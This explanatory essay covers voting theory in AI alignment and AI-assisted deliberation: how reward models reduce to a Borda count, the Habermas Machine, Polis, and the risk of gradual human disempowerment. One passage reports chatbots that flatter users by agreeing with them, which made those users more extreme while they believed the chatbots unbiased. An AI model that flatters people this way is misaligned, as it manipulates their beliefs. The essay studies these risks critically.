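Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that when a company fits scores to the pooled judgements of people who differ, the scores rank the answers in the same order as a Borda count. This result assumes enough data and no restriction on the scores.

At the best fit, each answer's average predicted win rate against the others equals its average actual win rate, since otherwise raising or lowering its score would improve the fit. A higher score always means a higher average predicted win rate, so the scores rank the answers in the same order as their actual win rates. An answer's average win rate is its Borda count on a different scale.

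Suppose 100 annotators judge three answers. Of these, 55 rank them A, B, C and 45 rank them B, C, A. With 2, 1 and 0 points for first, second and third place, A gets 110 points, B gets 145 and C gets 45. B wins, although a majority prefers A to B. The fitted model even gets the direction of that majority wrong:

| Comparison | Annotators who prefer the first answer | Fitted model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
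| A or B | 55% | 37% |
| A or C | 55% | 73% |
| B or C | 100% | 82% |

More data wouldn't help, because no set of three scores can reproduce all three percentages. The final stage of training then magnifies the difference. In the simplest theory, the trained model gives an answer with a probability proportional to

p₀ e^(kr),

where p₀ is the original probability, r is the score and k is how hard the company pushes towards high scores. If each answer starts at one in three, the trained model gives B about 55% of the time when k is 1 and 93% of the time when k is 5.

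B may well be the right choice. Nobody ranks it last, whereas 45 people rank A last, and the other 55 may prefer A only slightly. The Borda count tends to favour answers that most people find acceptable, though critics complain that this produces bland winners. But here a Borda count decided the matter without the annotators' knowledge, and perhaps without the company's.

Seemingly minor technical choices can also change the winner. Halpern and colleagues note that many developers first replace the annotators' split verdict on each pair with the majority's choice. A then beats both other answers and wins. A also wins if the comparisons leave out C, or if the language model produces a slightly reworded copy of A that everyone ranks just below the original. With the copy included, rankings award 3, 2, 1 and 0 points, so A would get 210 points and B 190. Language models often produce near-copies.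 Researchers have proposed giving less weight to answers that closely resemble others, but someone then has to decide how similar answers must be to count less.

Annotators who understood the rule could exploit it. If 36 of the 55 who favour A claimed to like C better than B, B would drop to 109 points and A would win with 110. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that every reasonable voting rule for three or more options sometimes rewards such misreporting. Ratings have the same problem if the company averages them. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, two people rate an answer 6 and a third thinks it deserves a 3. She can pull the average down from 5 to 4 by claiming 0. The median would stay at 6 whatever she claimed, but it would not reflect how strongly she objected.

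Unlike the Borda count, a real reward model can rank an answer that every annotator preferred below the alternative, according to a proof described by Halpern and colleagues. The model has to score every possible answer with the same parameters, so a better fit on other comparisons can outweigh the error on that pair. Annotators probably rarely agree completely, so the result matters mainly because it shows how little the method guarantees.

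Developers can at least detect disagreement among annotators. Siththaranjan and colleagues built reward models that estimate a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score. They tested these on data in which some annotators had judged the helpfulness of answers and others their harmlessness. On prompts written to trick chatbots into harmful replies, a standard reward model scored the harmful reply above the safe one 25% of the time. One of the new models, which judged each answer by the low end of its range, did so 13% of the time and was almost as good at recognising helpful answers. A company could also use the ranges to find questions that divide its annotators, and then decide openly what to do about them.

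### Strong wishes and weak ones

Pairwise choices show which option a person prefers but not how strongly. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to college, trained on feedback from mostly well-off customers. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American subsidy for students from low-income families, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. The majority saves a little time, but poorer students may lose their chance of a degree. No method can reliably find the option with the highest average benefit from such comparisons alone. But if strong preferences were given more weight, a fanatical minority could outvote everyone else.

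Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how much average benefit this missing information can cost. They define a method's distortion as the highest achievable average benefit divided by the average benefit the method delivers, in the worst case. A distortion of 2 means that people could end up with half of what was possible. In their model, each option is worth between 0 and 1 to each person, and people choose by the Bradley–Terry formula with their own values, multiplied by a number β. The higher β is, the more reliably people pick what they prefer. If each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

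D = (β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

when there are many options. For a β of 5, D is about 2.5.

A city could run into this problem when it compares a night bus with a long list of small improvements. Suppose the bus is worth 1 to a fifth of the residents and nothing to the rest, while each small improvement is worth 0.1 to the rest and nothing to that fifth. With a β of 5, residents who need the bus choose it 99% of the time. The others have only a weak preference for the small improvements, so they still choose the bus 38% of the time. The bus therefore wins about half of its comparisons, as does every small improvement, and the results give the city no reason to pick it. Yet the bus has an average benefit of 0.2, compared with 0.08 for each small improvement.

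RLHF can do worse than this minimum. Without the penalty for moving away from the original model, its distortion is at least about β when β is large, which is twice the minimum. With the penalty, its distortion can grow exponentially with β, or even be unlimited if the company chooses the pairs in certain ways.

A newer method, Nash learning from human feedback, does as well as any method can under these assumptions. It uses no scores and searches for a mix of answers that no other mix would beat in more than half of comparisons. In the example with 100 annotators, it always gives A. For Dina, Emil and Farah, it would choose each option a third of the time. Varying the choice like this suits a chatbot, which can answer differently on different days, better than a city that can spend its grant only once.

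These are worst cases, and typical losses may be much smaller. Asking more questions could also reduce them. If each resident made two comparisons, the city would notice that the same people chose the bus both times. Halpern and colleagues report proofs that, under certain conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to work out which kinds of preference exist and how common each is. A developer could then maximise the average benefit or give priority to those who would otherwise do worst, but would need a reason from outside the mathematics to choose between these aims.

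### Making the rule explicit

Conitzer and colleagues propose that developers choose the voting rule deliberately. In their simplest scheme, a jury ranks several answers to each prompt, a stated rule combines the rankings, and the reward model learns from the collective ranking. In another, the developer simulates ratings for a representative sample of the public and combines them. This would correct for an unrepresentative group of annotators, but it has all the problems of simulated respondents.

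A system also doesn't always have to give one answer. The rule could select three answers that between them represent most people, and the chatbot could present them all. A developer could train several reward models, each reflecting a different pattern of judgements, or different communities could build their own systems. Conitzer and colleagues compare this to a group of friends who split up between two restaurants. Splitting up works less well for a government that needs one system for all its citizens.

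Voting rules normally need a list of options before anyone votes. Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Social Choice*, remove this restriction by having a language model write the options. People first describe their views in their own words. The model then predicts how well a statement would express each person's view, and writes statements that a chosen group should rate highly. To represent 100 people with five statements, the method looks for a statement that 20 of them would rate as highly as possible. It adds this statement to the list, sets those 20 people aside and repeats with the rest. If the model's predictions were perfect, no group of 20 or more could find a statement that they all rated at or above a certain level when they all rated every statement on the list below that level.

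Fish and colleagues tried this with the views of 100 Americans on abortion. Of the five statements this produced, three favoured abortion rights, one opposed them, and one expressed discomfort with abortion but wanted it to be legal in cases of hardship. The researchers then asked 100 other people to rate the statements, and assigned 20 of them to each statement. Of the 100 people, 84 said their assigned statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally". When the researchers simply asked GPT-4o to write five representative statements, the figure was 78. Most of the success therefore came from the language model rather than the voting theory, although the theory provides a guarantee that a simple request doesn't.

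Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), in a sequel also titled *Generative Social Choice*, allow for errors in the model's predictions and limit the list by its total length. If nine people in ten hold one opinion, that opinion gets nine-tenths of the space, so a reader can't mistake a small minority for half the population. Their version did better than four simpler methods on sets of drug reviews and on proposals for improving a city. In both studies, though, the output only describes what people think, and doesn't determine what the law on abortion should be or which proposal the city should pay for.

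### Budgets, leaderboards and model rules

City budgets offer a clearer test, because the vote decides how money is spent. Many cities let residents vote on local projects and fund those with the most votes until the money runs out. Suppose a city has £100,000 and each project costs £10,000. If 60 voters from the centre all back ten projects there, and 40 from the estate all back ten others, the centre gets everything. Under a rule called the method of equal shares, each voter controls £1,000, and a project goes ahead if its supporters can pay for it together. The centre then gets six projects and the estate four. The Swiss town of Aarau used this rule in 2023 to divide 50,000 francs, and funded 17 projects where the usual count would have funded 7.

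Public bodies have also used software to sort opinions. On Polis, a website that Taiwan's government has used in making national policy, participants submit statements and vote on one another's. The software picks out statements that represent the main groups. For a food charity in Pittsburgh, Min Kyung Lee and colleagues (2019) built a model of each participant's preferences. They combined the models' rankings by a Borda count, a rule they had chosen openly, to select which organisation should receive each donation.

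Chatbot Arena, a public website that ranks AI models, uses the Bradley–Terry formula. Visitors enter a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and choose the better one. Gölz and colleagues point out that the ranking is in effect a Borda count, so the top model isn't necessarily the most useful on average. The site also shows new and highly ranked models more often, which can affect the ranking.

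The best-known experiment in combining public preferences into rules for a chatbot is *Collective Constitutional AI*, which Anthropic ran with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, in 2023. About 1,000 Americans used Polis to propose and vote on principles, contributing 1,127 statements and casting 38,252 votes. The researchers turned the statements with wide support into a "constitution", a written list of principles for training a model, and trained a model on it. About half of this constitution's content overlapped with Anthropic's own. Anthropic decided how much of the public's constitution to use in its products, and when it released its Claude 3 models in 2024, it reported taking one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights.

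### What a ranking leaves out

Even a fair rule can use only what voters put on the ballot. In *Rational Fools* (1977), the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen objected that economists use a single ranking to represent a person's interests, her view of what ought to happen and her actual choices, although these can differ. He distinguished sympathy, which is feeling worse because of another person's troubles, from commitment, which is acting on a principle despite expecting to be worse off for it.

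Suppose three people vote for the night bus. A nurse needs it to get home, and a father would worry less about his daughter if it ran. A retired driver will never use it and will pay more tax for it, but she thinks the town owes its night workers a way home. Their ballots are identical, though their reasons differ. If the council offered each of them £100 a year to give up the bus, the nurse might accept, but the retired driver would consider the offer irrelevant. Sen suggested that people could also rank their possible preference rankings, for instance by how moral each ranking is. This resembles Frankfurt's idea of wants about wants.

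In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) apply this kind of criticism to AI. They argue that people work out their preferences from values and reasons, often only when they have to choose, and that some values may have no common scale. A resident who can't say whether hospital access matters more than her neighbours' company will still tick a box if the council makes her, and the software will treat the tick as a settled preference. They therefore reject satisfying combined preferences as the goal of AI. They propose instead that a system should follow standards suited to its role, such as those of a good assistant, and that the people it affects should negotiate these standards.

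Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, add that preferences mix values with addictions, fads and social pressure. Economists have tried to correct for this, for example by ignoring choices that people made while addicted or badly informed. But someone has to decide what counts as badly informed, and they can't do that from the preferences alone. A ranking also makes a dispute look like a difference in taste. One group may put free speech above moderation because free speech helps people find the truth, while another may put moderation first because it protects dignity. The groups could answer each other's arguments, but a voting rule receives only their opposite rankings.

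Edelman and colleagues want AI systems to use "thick models of value", structured descriptions of what people care about and why. They acknowledge that these models are still mostly theoretical, with few working examples.

Defenders of aggregation can answer parts of this criticism. Ratings and repeated comparisons recover some information about how strongly people hold their preferences, although people have an incentive to exaggerate their ratings. To capture voters' reasons, Conitzer and colleagues suggest asking each voter to justify her ranking by how well each answer meets a list of principles, and then teaching the system the principles separately. Fish and colleagues start from people's own words. People can also exchange reasons before they vote, so the ballot doesn't have to record them.

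Leaving reasons off the ballot also protects voters. The nurse doesn't have to explain her shifts to the council or persuade anyone that her need is respectable, and her vote counts as much as the vote of someone who argues better. An AI system that weighed reasons would have to judge which were good. Negotiated standards don't remove the need for a voting rule. If 55 people want an assistant that gives blunt medical advice, 45 want a cautious one, and neither group gives way, they still need a way to decide.

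### Who chooses the voters, the options and the rule

In RLHF, the preferences often come from paid annotators whom companies recruit through online platforms such as Mechanical Turk and Upwork, though the system's answers may affect people outside this group. Conitzer and colleagues suggest choosing annotators by lot to match the population, as some citizens' assemblies do, or letting the people affected elect them. Either method requires first deciding who is affected. The sample for *Collective Constitutional AI* was American, whereas Claude has users in many countries.

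The language model usually writes the options. If it never produces some answer D, the annotators' choices can't show that they prefer D, even if all 100 do. Letting annotators write their own answers would help, and so would the statements that Polis users submit. In the bus case, the estate's residents could propose a night service themselves.

People could vote on the voting rule, but that vote would need its own rule. In practice, they can avoid an endless series of votes by agreeing on a rule before they know whom it will favour, and on a way to change it later. RLHF currently gives annotators neither opportunity. It partly passes the test of responsiveness, because the result depends on their choices, but the company sets the goal and the method of counting. If the company published the rankings and the rule, the 55 people who preferred A could work out why B had won. They could then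 argue for a different rule, and the other 45 could explain why they prefer to keep the Borda count.

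## Deliberation with AI assistance

If the annotators argue about the Borda count, they will be deliberating, which means exchanging reasons before a decision and possibly changing their minds. Discussion can change the preferences that a vote would otherwise just record, and it can produce options that nobody thought to put on the ballot.

### What discussion adds to a count

Suppose the council invites Dina, Emil and Farah, whose rankings formed a cycle, to talk before they vote again. Dina wants the night bus because her hospital shift ends at eleven. Emil wants the hospital bus for his mother's appointments, and ranked the night bus last because he assumed it was for people going to bars. Farah wants lower fares because she needs two tickets to get to the hospital. She suggests running the hospital bus until midnight on a single ticket. The grant would just cover this, and all three prefer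 it to their original first choices.

No voting rule could have picked that option, because nobody had listed it. Emil has also learned that he doesn't mind paying for a night service. The three now share a purpose, getting people to and from the hospital at any hour, which they can also apply to next year's grant.

Real discussions often go worse. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, note that public meetings favour people with time, confidence and rhetorical skill, and tend to leave out shift workers such as Dina. Organisers of citizens' assemblies reduce this problem by choosing members by lot and paying them, but an assembly usually has only 50 to 200 members.

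Habermas gave the best-known account of why discussion matters to legitimacy. In *Between Facts and Norms* (1992), he argued that a law is legitimate only if everyone it affects could agree to it in a discussion decided by reasons rather than by threats or money. He did not expect a whole country to hold such a discussion. In his account, people notice problems and form opinions in conversations, associations and the press, and parliaments and courts turn some of these opinions into binding decisions. On this view, a majority vote settles a question only for the time being, and the losing side can reopen the argument.

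Three years later, Habermas debated "public reason" with the American philosopher John Rawls. Rawls held that citizens should justify basic laws by reasons that others could reasonably accept, whatever their religion or philosophy. Habermas replied that nobody can work out those reasons alone, and that people have to test them on one another. If he is right, a council can't replace residents' discussion with a model that predicts which reasons they would accept. *Deliberation as a condition for meaningful participation in health and healthcare research*, which draws on Habermas, argues that participants should also be able to challenge how organisers have framed an issue, not just give opinions within that frame.

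The political theorist Hélène Landemore argues in *Democratic Reason* (2013) that inclusive groups tend to reach better answers. She relies partly on a 2004 theorem by Lu Hong and Scott Page. In their model, each person improves a proposal in her own way until she gets stuck. People with similar training tend to get stuck in the same place, where someone who thinks differently may see a further step. Under certain conditions, a varied group therefore does better than a group of the best individual problem-solvers. Since nobody knows in advance whose way of thinking a problem will need, Landemore favours including everyone or choosing people by lot.

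The mathematician Abigail Thompson objected in 2014 that the theorem is close to trivial and proves little about real groups. The theorem also assumes that everyone agrees which of two answers is better. This assumption is reasonable once Dina, Emil and Farah have agreed to improve access to the hospital, but less so while they are still arguing about what the buses are for. Landemore's argument is therefore stronger for choosing means than for choosing ends.

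### The Habermas Machine

The best-known attempt to extend deliberation with AI is a system from Google DeepMind called the Habermas Machine, which Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) describe in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. It works like a mediator who sees each party privately and then proposes a text that all of them might accept. For a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, a group of about five people goes through these steps:

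1. Each participant has five minutes to write an opinion in private. The average length was 65 words.
2. A language model drafts candidate "group statements" from the opinions.
3. A second model reads each participant's opinion and predicts how she would rank the candidates.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and selects a winner.
5. The participants rank several such winners themselves, and the same rule selects one.
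6. Each participant writes a private critique of that statement. The system drafts new versions that take account of the critiques, and the participants rank those.
7. They choose between the first winning statement and the revised one.

*Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) reports that 16 candidate statements enter each simulated election and that participants then rank four winners. The voting rule, the Schulze method, prevents near-identical candidates from splitting the vote, so the reworded copy that changed the Borda winner in the earlier example would make no difference here. When the researchers tested the system with parts removed, they found that the simulated election contributed most to people's approval of the statements.

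The experiments involved 5,734 adults in Britain. In 75 groups, the researchers randomly chose one member as mediator, gave that person some training and offered a bonus for each statement the group liked best. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the human mediator's 56% of the time. The machine's statements were longer, at 126 words against 105, but participants still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length. Outside raters found them clearer and more informative, though no more likely to include the minority's view. The human mediators were amateurs. They also had no critique stage, so the comparison covers only first drafts.

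Tessler and colleagues measured shifts in opinion by subtracting the percentage of a group on one side of an issue from the percentage on the other. A five-person group scores 20 if it splits three to two and 60 if it splits four to one, so one person joining the majority adds 40 points. The score rose by about eight points on average, equivalent to one person joining the majority in one of every five groups. It did not rise in groups that only read and rated one another's opinions. But an exploratory analysis found similar convergence where the human mediator's statement had won, so the effect may come from having a mediator rather than from AI in particular.

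Critiques increased the weight of minority opinions in the group statements. On average, 29% of a group held the minority position, and that position had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements, measured by how close their wording was to each side's opinions. After the critiques, the weight rose to 0.36, and participants preferred the revised statement about two-thirds of the time.

The researchers also ran a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people who matched the British population in age, ethnicity and other respects. Over three one-hour sessions, support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter rose from 39% to 51%. Views on Brexit didn't change. Every group in the assembly used the machine, so its effect can't be separated from the effect of spending an hour thinking about the questions.

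Unlike ordinary assemblies, this one did not hear expert evidence. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) points out that the machine looks for common ground among people who are already informed, but doesn't inform them. If all five members of a group believe the same false claim about asylum law, they may get a clear, balanced statement that repeats it.

### Agreement or shared reasoning

The experiments used a language model from 2022, and no independent team appears to have published a replication. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) mostly analyse the original results. They acknowledge that nobody has tested the machine on groups larger than five, and propose a way to use it with 1,000 residents. The system would find common ground at 100 virtual tables of ten, then among clusters of ten tables, and finally among the ten clusters.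 Residents could check the statement at each level.

This could leave out the concerns of a thinly spread minority. If 100 of the 1,000 residents share a concern and the organisers seat people at random, about 35 tables will have nobody who holds it, and most of the rest will have only one or two. If each table's statement leaves out points that only one or two members made, the concern could disappear in the first round. Residents' critiques might restore it, as they did in groups of five, but that would need testing.

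Critics also question the goal of consensus. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's argument that optimising for consensus may conflict with deliberation, since Habermas did not think discussions should be organised to produce agreement. *Computation and Deliberation*, an article on the Communications of the ACM's site, accepts the statistics but raises the concern that the human relationships built through deliberation could be lost. Participants in the experiments never spoke to one another, which may have made them more candid but gave them little chance to build trust. However, the machine's group statement can describe a disagreement, and people may endorse it as fair without sharing every view in it.

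Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, argues that high rankings can't show that participants reasoned together. They may have worked through their differences, or the software may have found wording that none of them minded. To tell these apart, he recommends the Deliberative Reason Index, which political scientists have used in 19 citizens' assemblies and similar events. Participants rate statements about an issue and rank a few policies, before and after the discussion. For each pair of people, let ρ_C be the correlation between their ratings and ρ_P the correlation between their rankings. The index is

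DRI = 1 − 2 × average of |ρ_C − ρ_P|.

Suppose Dina and Emil hold similar views about the facts and values at stake (ρ_C = 0.7) but rank the policies in almost unrelated ways (ρ_P = −0.1). Their index is −0.6. If discussion brings ρ_C to 0.5 and ρ_P to 0.3, the index rises to 0.6. They still disagree about what to do, but their level of agreement on policies is now closer to their level of agreement on facts and values.

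Nobody seems to have applied this index to users of the Habermas Machine. Participants changed their positions, which suggests that they did more than approve of good prose, but they may have been responding to a persuasive text. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues checked whether statements slanted towards one side drew people to that side, and found no clear relationship.

### How Polis finds agreement

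Polis participants write statements and vote to agree, disagree or pass on one another's, but they can't reply to them. The software analyzes only the votes, not the meaning of the statements. It arranges the votes in a table with a row for each person and a column for each statement. It then uses principal component analysis to find the directions in which the rows differ most, and places everyone on a two-dimensional map using those directions. A clustering algorithm groups people who are close together on the map, which means they voted alike.

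To find statements that several groups accept, Polis multiplies the groups' rates of agreement. For a statement s, the score is roughly

C(s) = p₁(s) × p₂(s) × … × p_k(s),

where p₁(s) is the share of voters in group 1 who agree with s, and so on for k groups. Suppose the votes reveal a group of 80 people, mostly from the city centre, and a group of 20, mostly from the estate.

| Statement | Centre group agrees | Estate group agrees | Everyone | Score |
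|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Spend the money on the busiest routes" | 90% | 10% | 74% | 0.09 |
| "No district should be without a bus after ten" | 65% | 60% | 64% | 0.39 |

The statement about busy routes wins a simple count, but the one about buses after ten scores much higher. A small group can therefore keep a statement it rejects from counting as common ground. Vague statements may also score well, since few people object to "buses should be reliable".

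In 2015 Taiwan used Polis to discuss how to regulate Uber. Participants who disagreed about the company found that they agreed on matters such as passenger insurance, and the government drew on these points in new rules the following year. Enríquez and colleagues prefer this approach in principle. They argue that software supports deliberation when it finds agreement among statements people wrote, but may replace deliberation when it writes the consensus itself. The contrast is less sharp in practice, because users of the Habermas Machine can criticise a draft or vote it down, while Polis users only vote on separate statements. Emil could agree with "the hospital bus should run later" without learning that Dina needs it to get home.

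### Public input into AI models

Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* experiment, which used Polis, is one of the few cases where researchers have measured how public input changed an AI model. They trained one model on a constitution based on public input and another on the company's own. In the 2024 paper, Saffron Huang, Divya Siddarth and colleagues reported that the public model showed less bias on a test covering nine social categories, including age, disability and religion. The two models did about equally well on language and mathematics. When asked about contentious topics, the public model was more likely to reframe the matter positively, while the company's model tended to refuse.

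The changes were real but modest, and the company did the measuring. Participants also had little opportunity to deliberate, since Polis has no replies.

OpenAI funded ten teams in 2023 to design ways for the public to influence AI. Moats and Ganguly (2025), in *Bringing AI participation down to scale*, reviewed the results and found the teams shared several largely unspoken assumptions. The two researchers encourage other kinds of participation, perhaps organised from outside the technology industry. In August 2025, OpenAI reported comparing its written rules for model behaviour with the views of more than 1,000 people from several countries. It changed some of the rules where the two differed and postponed or declined other changes. Readers can trace how public input led to decisions, but participants judged answers separately, and the company decided which of their views to adopt.

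In early 2025, nearly 8,000 residents of Bowling Green, Kentucky, and the surrounding county used Polis to say what they wanted for the next 25 years. They submitted about 4,000 ideas and cast more than a million votes, and AI tools from Google helped summarise the results for local planners. It will take years to see which ideas the county carries out, and some of those might have happened without the exercise.

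### Summaries that leave people out

No official can read 4,000 ideas closely, so the summary may be all that decision-makers see. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested how well 18 language models summarized opinions Americans wrote about ten questions, with 300 people answering each. Summary quality improved as the models read up to about 100 opinions, then levelled off. The order of the opinions made no meaningful difference.

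For two of the questions, the researchers collected 1,000 new opinions and asked each writer whether most Americans would disagree with her. Summaries represented the writers who said yes less well than the others. On a scale from 0 to 1, the gap was up to 0.08 for a question about tariffs and about 0.02 for a question about how AI had changed people's lives. The researchers also used software to find opinions with unusual content, such as a claim that tariffs help restart conversations about race. These opinions scored 0.03 to 0.04 lower on average. Randomly chosen groups of the same size showed almost no difference.

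The two kinds of minority hardly overlapped. Many people who felt alone in their opinion had written something quite common, often in an uncertain tone, while people with unusual arguments often didn't realise their arguments were unusual. An organiser who checks only whether the summary covers known minority groups could therefore miss both. The gaps are small, and the scores come from a model that imitates human judges only moderately well (a correlation of about 0.48), but a reason left out of a summary cannot influence the official who reads it.

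In Reboot Democracy's *Democracy's Compression Problem*, Beth Simone Noveck proposes five standards for such summaries. They should be faithful to what people said and preserve disagreement. Officials should be able to trace each point back to the original comments, and the people described should be able to contest it. The results also need a clear connection to a decision. The critique stage of the Habermas Machine suggests a practical way to let people contest a summary. Before the council sees it, the organisers could send it to the participants and ask what it leaves out. Someone who felt too unsure to press her point the first time may still notice that it is missing.

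### Who chooses the arguments people see

A large discussion also needs a way to decide which arguments each participant reads. Syed, Zanker and Silaghi (2026), in *Rules Before Oracles*, argue that in a binding vote this choice must follow a published rule that anyone can recompute. They give seven requirements:

- The same data and settings always produce the same selection.
- An argument's score depends only on that argument and a few directly linked to it.
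- It doesn't matter who wrote the argument.
- The software doesn't judge what the argument says.
- Auditors can reconstruct any past selection.
- Voters can see each part of the score and challenge it.
- Each voter controls her own settings.

A ranking system that learns from users' behaviour fails at least four of these requirements, however good its choices are. Syed and colleagues compare the requirements to the secret ballot, which people value for reasons other than accuracy.

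Under their own rule, participants endorse arguments and can mark one argument as supporting or answering another. The score of argument j is

s(j) = E(j) + α Σ w(j,k) E(k) + β Σ w(j,k) E(k),

where E(j) is the number of people who endorse j. The first sum covers arguments that j supports, and the second covers arguments that it answers. The weight w(j,k) says how much each link counts, and α and β are the voter's settings. Their worked example happens to be a night bus. With α and β at 0.5 and every w at 1, the arguments in favour score as follows:

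| Argument for the bus | Endorsements | Link | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift workers are stranded after 11 p.m. | 46 | None | 46 |
| Night buses reduce drink-driving crashes | 31 | Answers an objection with 9 endorsements | 35.5 |
| The city already owns the vehicles | 12 | Answers an objection with 39 endorsements | 31.5 |
| Shift workers mostly have low incomes | 4 | Supports an argument with 46 endorsements | 27 |
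| Fewer cars at night means lower emissions | 3 | None | 3 |

If a voter has room for two arguments on each side, she sees the top two from each. She doesn't see the argument about emissions, so that argument has less chance to gain endorsements. The rule can't promote a new argument that has neither endorsements nor useful links, so it depends on some people browsing at random.

Syed and colleagues tested the rule in about 17,000 simulated polls. Without an attack, it showed voters just over 80% of the reasons in circulation. An approximately optimal selection, made by a program that could read what each argument was about, showed only about three percentage points more. So, at least in these simulations, a secret ranking system could have shown voters only a slightly wider range of reasons.

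A tenth of the simulated electorate then flooded the discussion with arguments that all gave the same few reasons. When every link counted in full, voters saw only about 43% of the reasons. When a link counted in proportion to the number of people who had independently made it, they saw about 60%. In a related test with a coordinated flood, a random selection covered slightly more reasons than the rule did. Random selection has no popularity score for a group to inflate, so a poll might reserve some places for arguments drawn by lot. No people took part in any of these tests, and real voters may not read what they are shown.

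### Letting a model form the opinion

Even with good summaries and fair selection, deliberation takes time. *Habermolt* (2026) identifies this as the main limit of existing systems, because AI speeds up mediation but participants still have to read, write and come back. The paper proposes giving each person an AI representative that forms and ranks opinions for her. Dina could then take part while she sleeps after a shift. But she wouldn't hear about Farah's two tickets, and her representative could accept a compromise she hadn't helped work out.

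Flechtner's experiments suggest that such representatives might also reason together less well than people do. In 1,320 simulated discussions, five AI agents discussed topics from 12 real citizens' assemblies. They scored 2.94 out of 4 for politeness, justification and engagement with others, close to a human comparison group's 2.98. But with detailed instructions on how to deliberate, their DRI rose by only about 0.03, compared with about 0.10 in the human assemblies, and on some ethical questions it fell. The agents' initial views were also only a third as varied as the humans', which undermines Landemore's reason for expecting a group to do better than its members. In a small pilot, profiles based on real participants made the agents' views more varied than the humans' but didn't improve their DRI.

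Unlike the agents on *Habermolt*, these agents did not represent particular people who could correct them. The results are therefore stronger evidence against simulated assemblies than against AI representatives in general, and they provide little evidence about software that helps people talk to one another.

Some evidence suggests that AI assistance need not steer people's opinions. In *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023) gave one person in an online political argument an assistant that suggested rewordings, which she could accept, edit or ignore. Her partner rated the conversation more highly, and both became more willing to let opponents speak, but neither changed position on the policy. Enríquez and colleagues describe an experiment in which a chatbot asked people to explain their views but gave them no new information. Their positions became less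 extreme, and they felt no less in control.

Enríquez and colleagues cite experiments in which chatbots that flattered users by agreeing with them made those users more extreme and more certain, yet the users considered the chatbots unbiased. They recommend judging such tools by the quality of deliberation rather than by user satisfaction. They also propose making AI help optional, offering several suggestions instead of one, having people approve anything a model writes for them, and deliberately slowing the process of reaching an AI-written conclusion. Some of these safeguards take extra time, which weakens the case for using AI to include busy people. A council could also pay participants for their time, as many assemblies do.

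### Informing a decision and making one

A deliberation can go well and still change nothing. Noveck warns that people become cynical if governments listen without acting. France's climate convention, which did not use AI mediation, shows how governments can fail to act on a deliberation. In 2019 and 2020, 150 citizens chosen by lot drew up 149 proposals, which President Macron had promised to pass on "without filter". He immediately rejected three, and the government and parliament later weakened or dropped many others.

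Ireland more clearly separated informing a decision from making it. A citizens' assembly recommended ending the country's near-total ban on abortion, a parliamentary committee examined the proposal, and in 2018 about two-thirds of voters approved the change in a referendum. This division makes sense because nobody elected the members of the assembly and other citizens can't remove them. The same is true of the 200 people who used the Habermas Machine.

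Enríquez and colleagues want AI to support the discussion around formal decisions but to be kept at a distance from the decisions themselves. Elected representatives can then correct the result if a summary is wrong or a group floods a website, but they can also ignore a result they dislike. The German-speaking region of Belgium partly addresses this by requiring its parliament to debate the recommendations of its citizens' assemblies and give reasons if it rejects them. A council that used Polis could accept the same duty before the first vote and publish the statements and votes so that residents could check its account of them.

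Deliberation can also set the goal of a system that then decides thousands of cases without further discussion. Tessler, Evans and colleagues describe how the United States changed how it allocates donated kidneys. The existing method gave weight to time on the waiting list and to the years of life a recipient could expect to gain. Patients and others objected that it might discriminate against older people and overlook medical urgency. After many rounds of public consultation, a new algorithm weighed ten factors, and doctors and patient groups widely praised it. The process took many years. AI could perhaps have shortened the work of collecting and summarising comments, but patients, doctors and officials would still have needed time to decide how much an older patient's claim should count against a younger one's.

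## Whether votes and rights keep their force when people are no longer needed

Votes, consultations and rights of appeal are useful only while institutions honour them. A council may honour them because its members believe in democracy or want to be re-elected. It also needs residents to pay taxes, drive buses and answer the town hall's telephones, so it must avoid losing too many of them. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this need has done much to keep institutions serving people's interests, and that AI will remove it.

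### The argument of Kulveit and colleagues

People influence institutions deliberately when they vote, buy, sue or strike, but they also do so without trying. A government that wants tax revenue has a reason to keep its workers healthy and educated even if none of them asks. A general who wants to seize power needs soldiers to obey him. The Moscow coup of August 1991 failed partly because troops would not storm the Russian parliament.

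The full argument rests on premises with very different support:

| Premise | Support for it |
|---|---|
| Economies and governments broadly give people what they want. | Evidence, though researchers dispute how far it holds |
| They do so partly because people vote and buy things, and partly because they need workers, taxpayers, soldiers and officials. | Historical evidence that both matter, but not of how much each contributes |
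| AI will be able to do most of what institutions need people for. | Forecast |
| Competition penalises institutions that keep people involved anyway. | Some evidence from companies, forecast for governments |
| Once institutions need people less, votes and purchases also lose force. | Forecast, with oil-funded states as a partial precedent |
| Losing influence in one system weakens it in the others. | Evidence that wealth affects politics, but only a forecast that the losses will compound |
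| People may end up permanently unable to command resources or influence events. | Forecast |

Links between systems could spread a loss of influence from one system to the others. Suppose a city automates its buses and the drivers lose their jobs. Their union no longer collects dues, so it can't pay for a campaign at the next council election. The new council automates more services, and fewer residents see firsthand how the city works. In *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, Kulveit complains that critics tend to consider one system at a time. They expect the state to redistribute income if wages fall, and democratic culture to restrain the state if it neglects its citizens. He writes that each reply is reasonable alone but relies on another system that would also need people less. The links could also help people keep their influence, and Davidson has asked why they wouldn't,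 given that people start out with influence in all of these systems.

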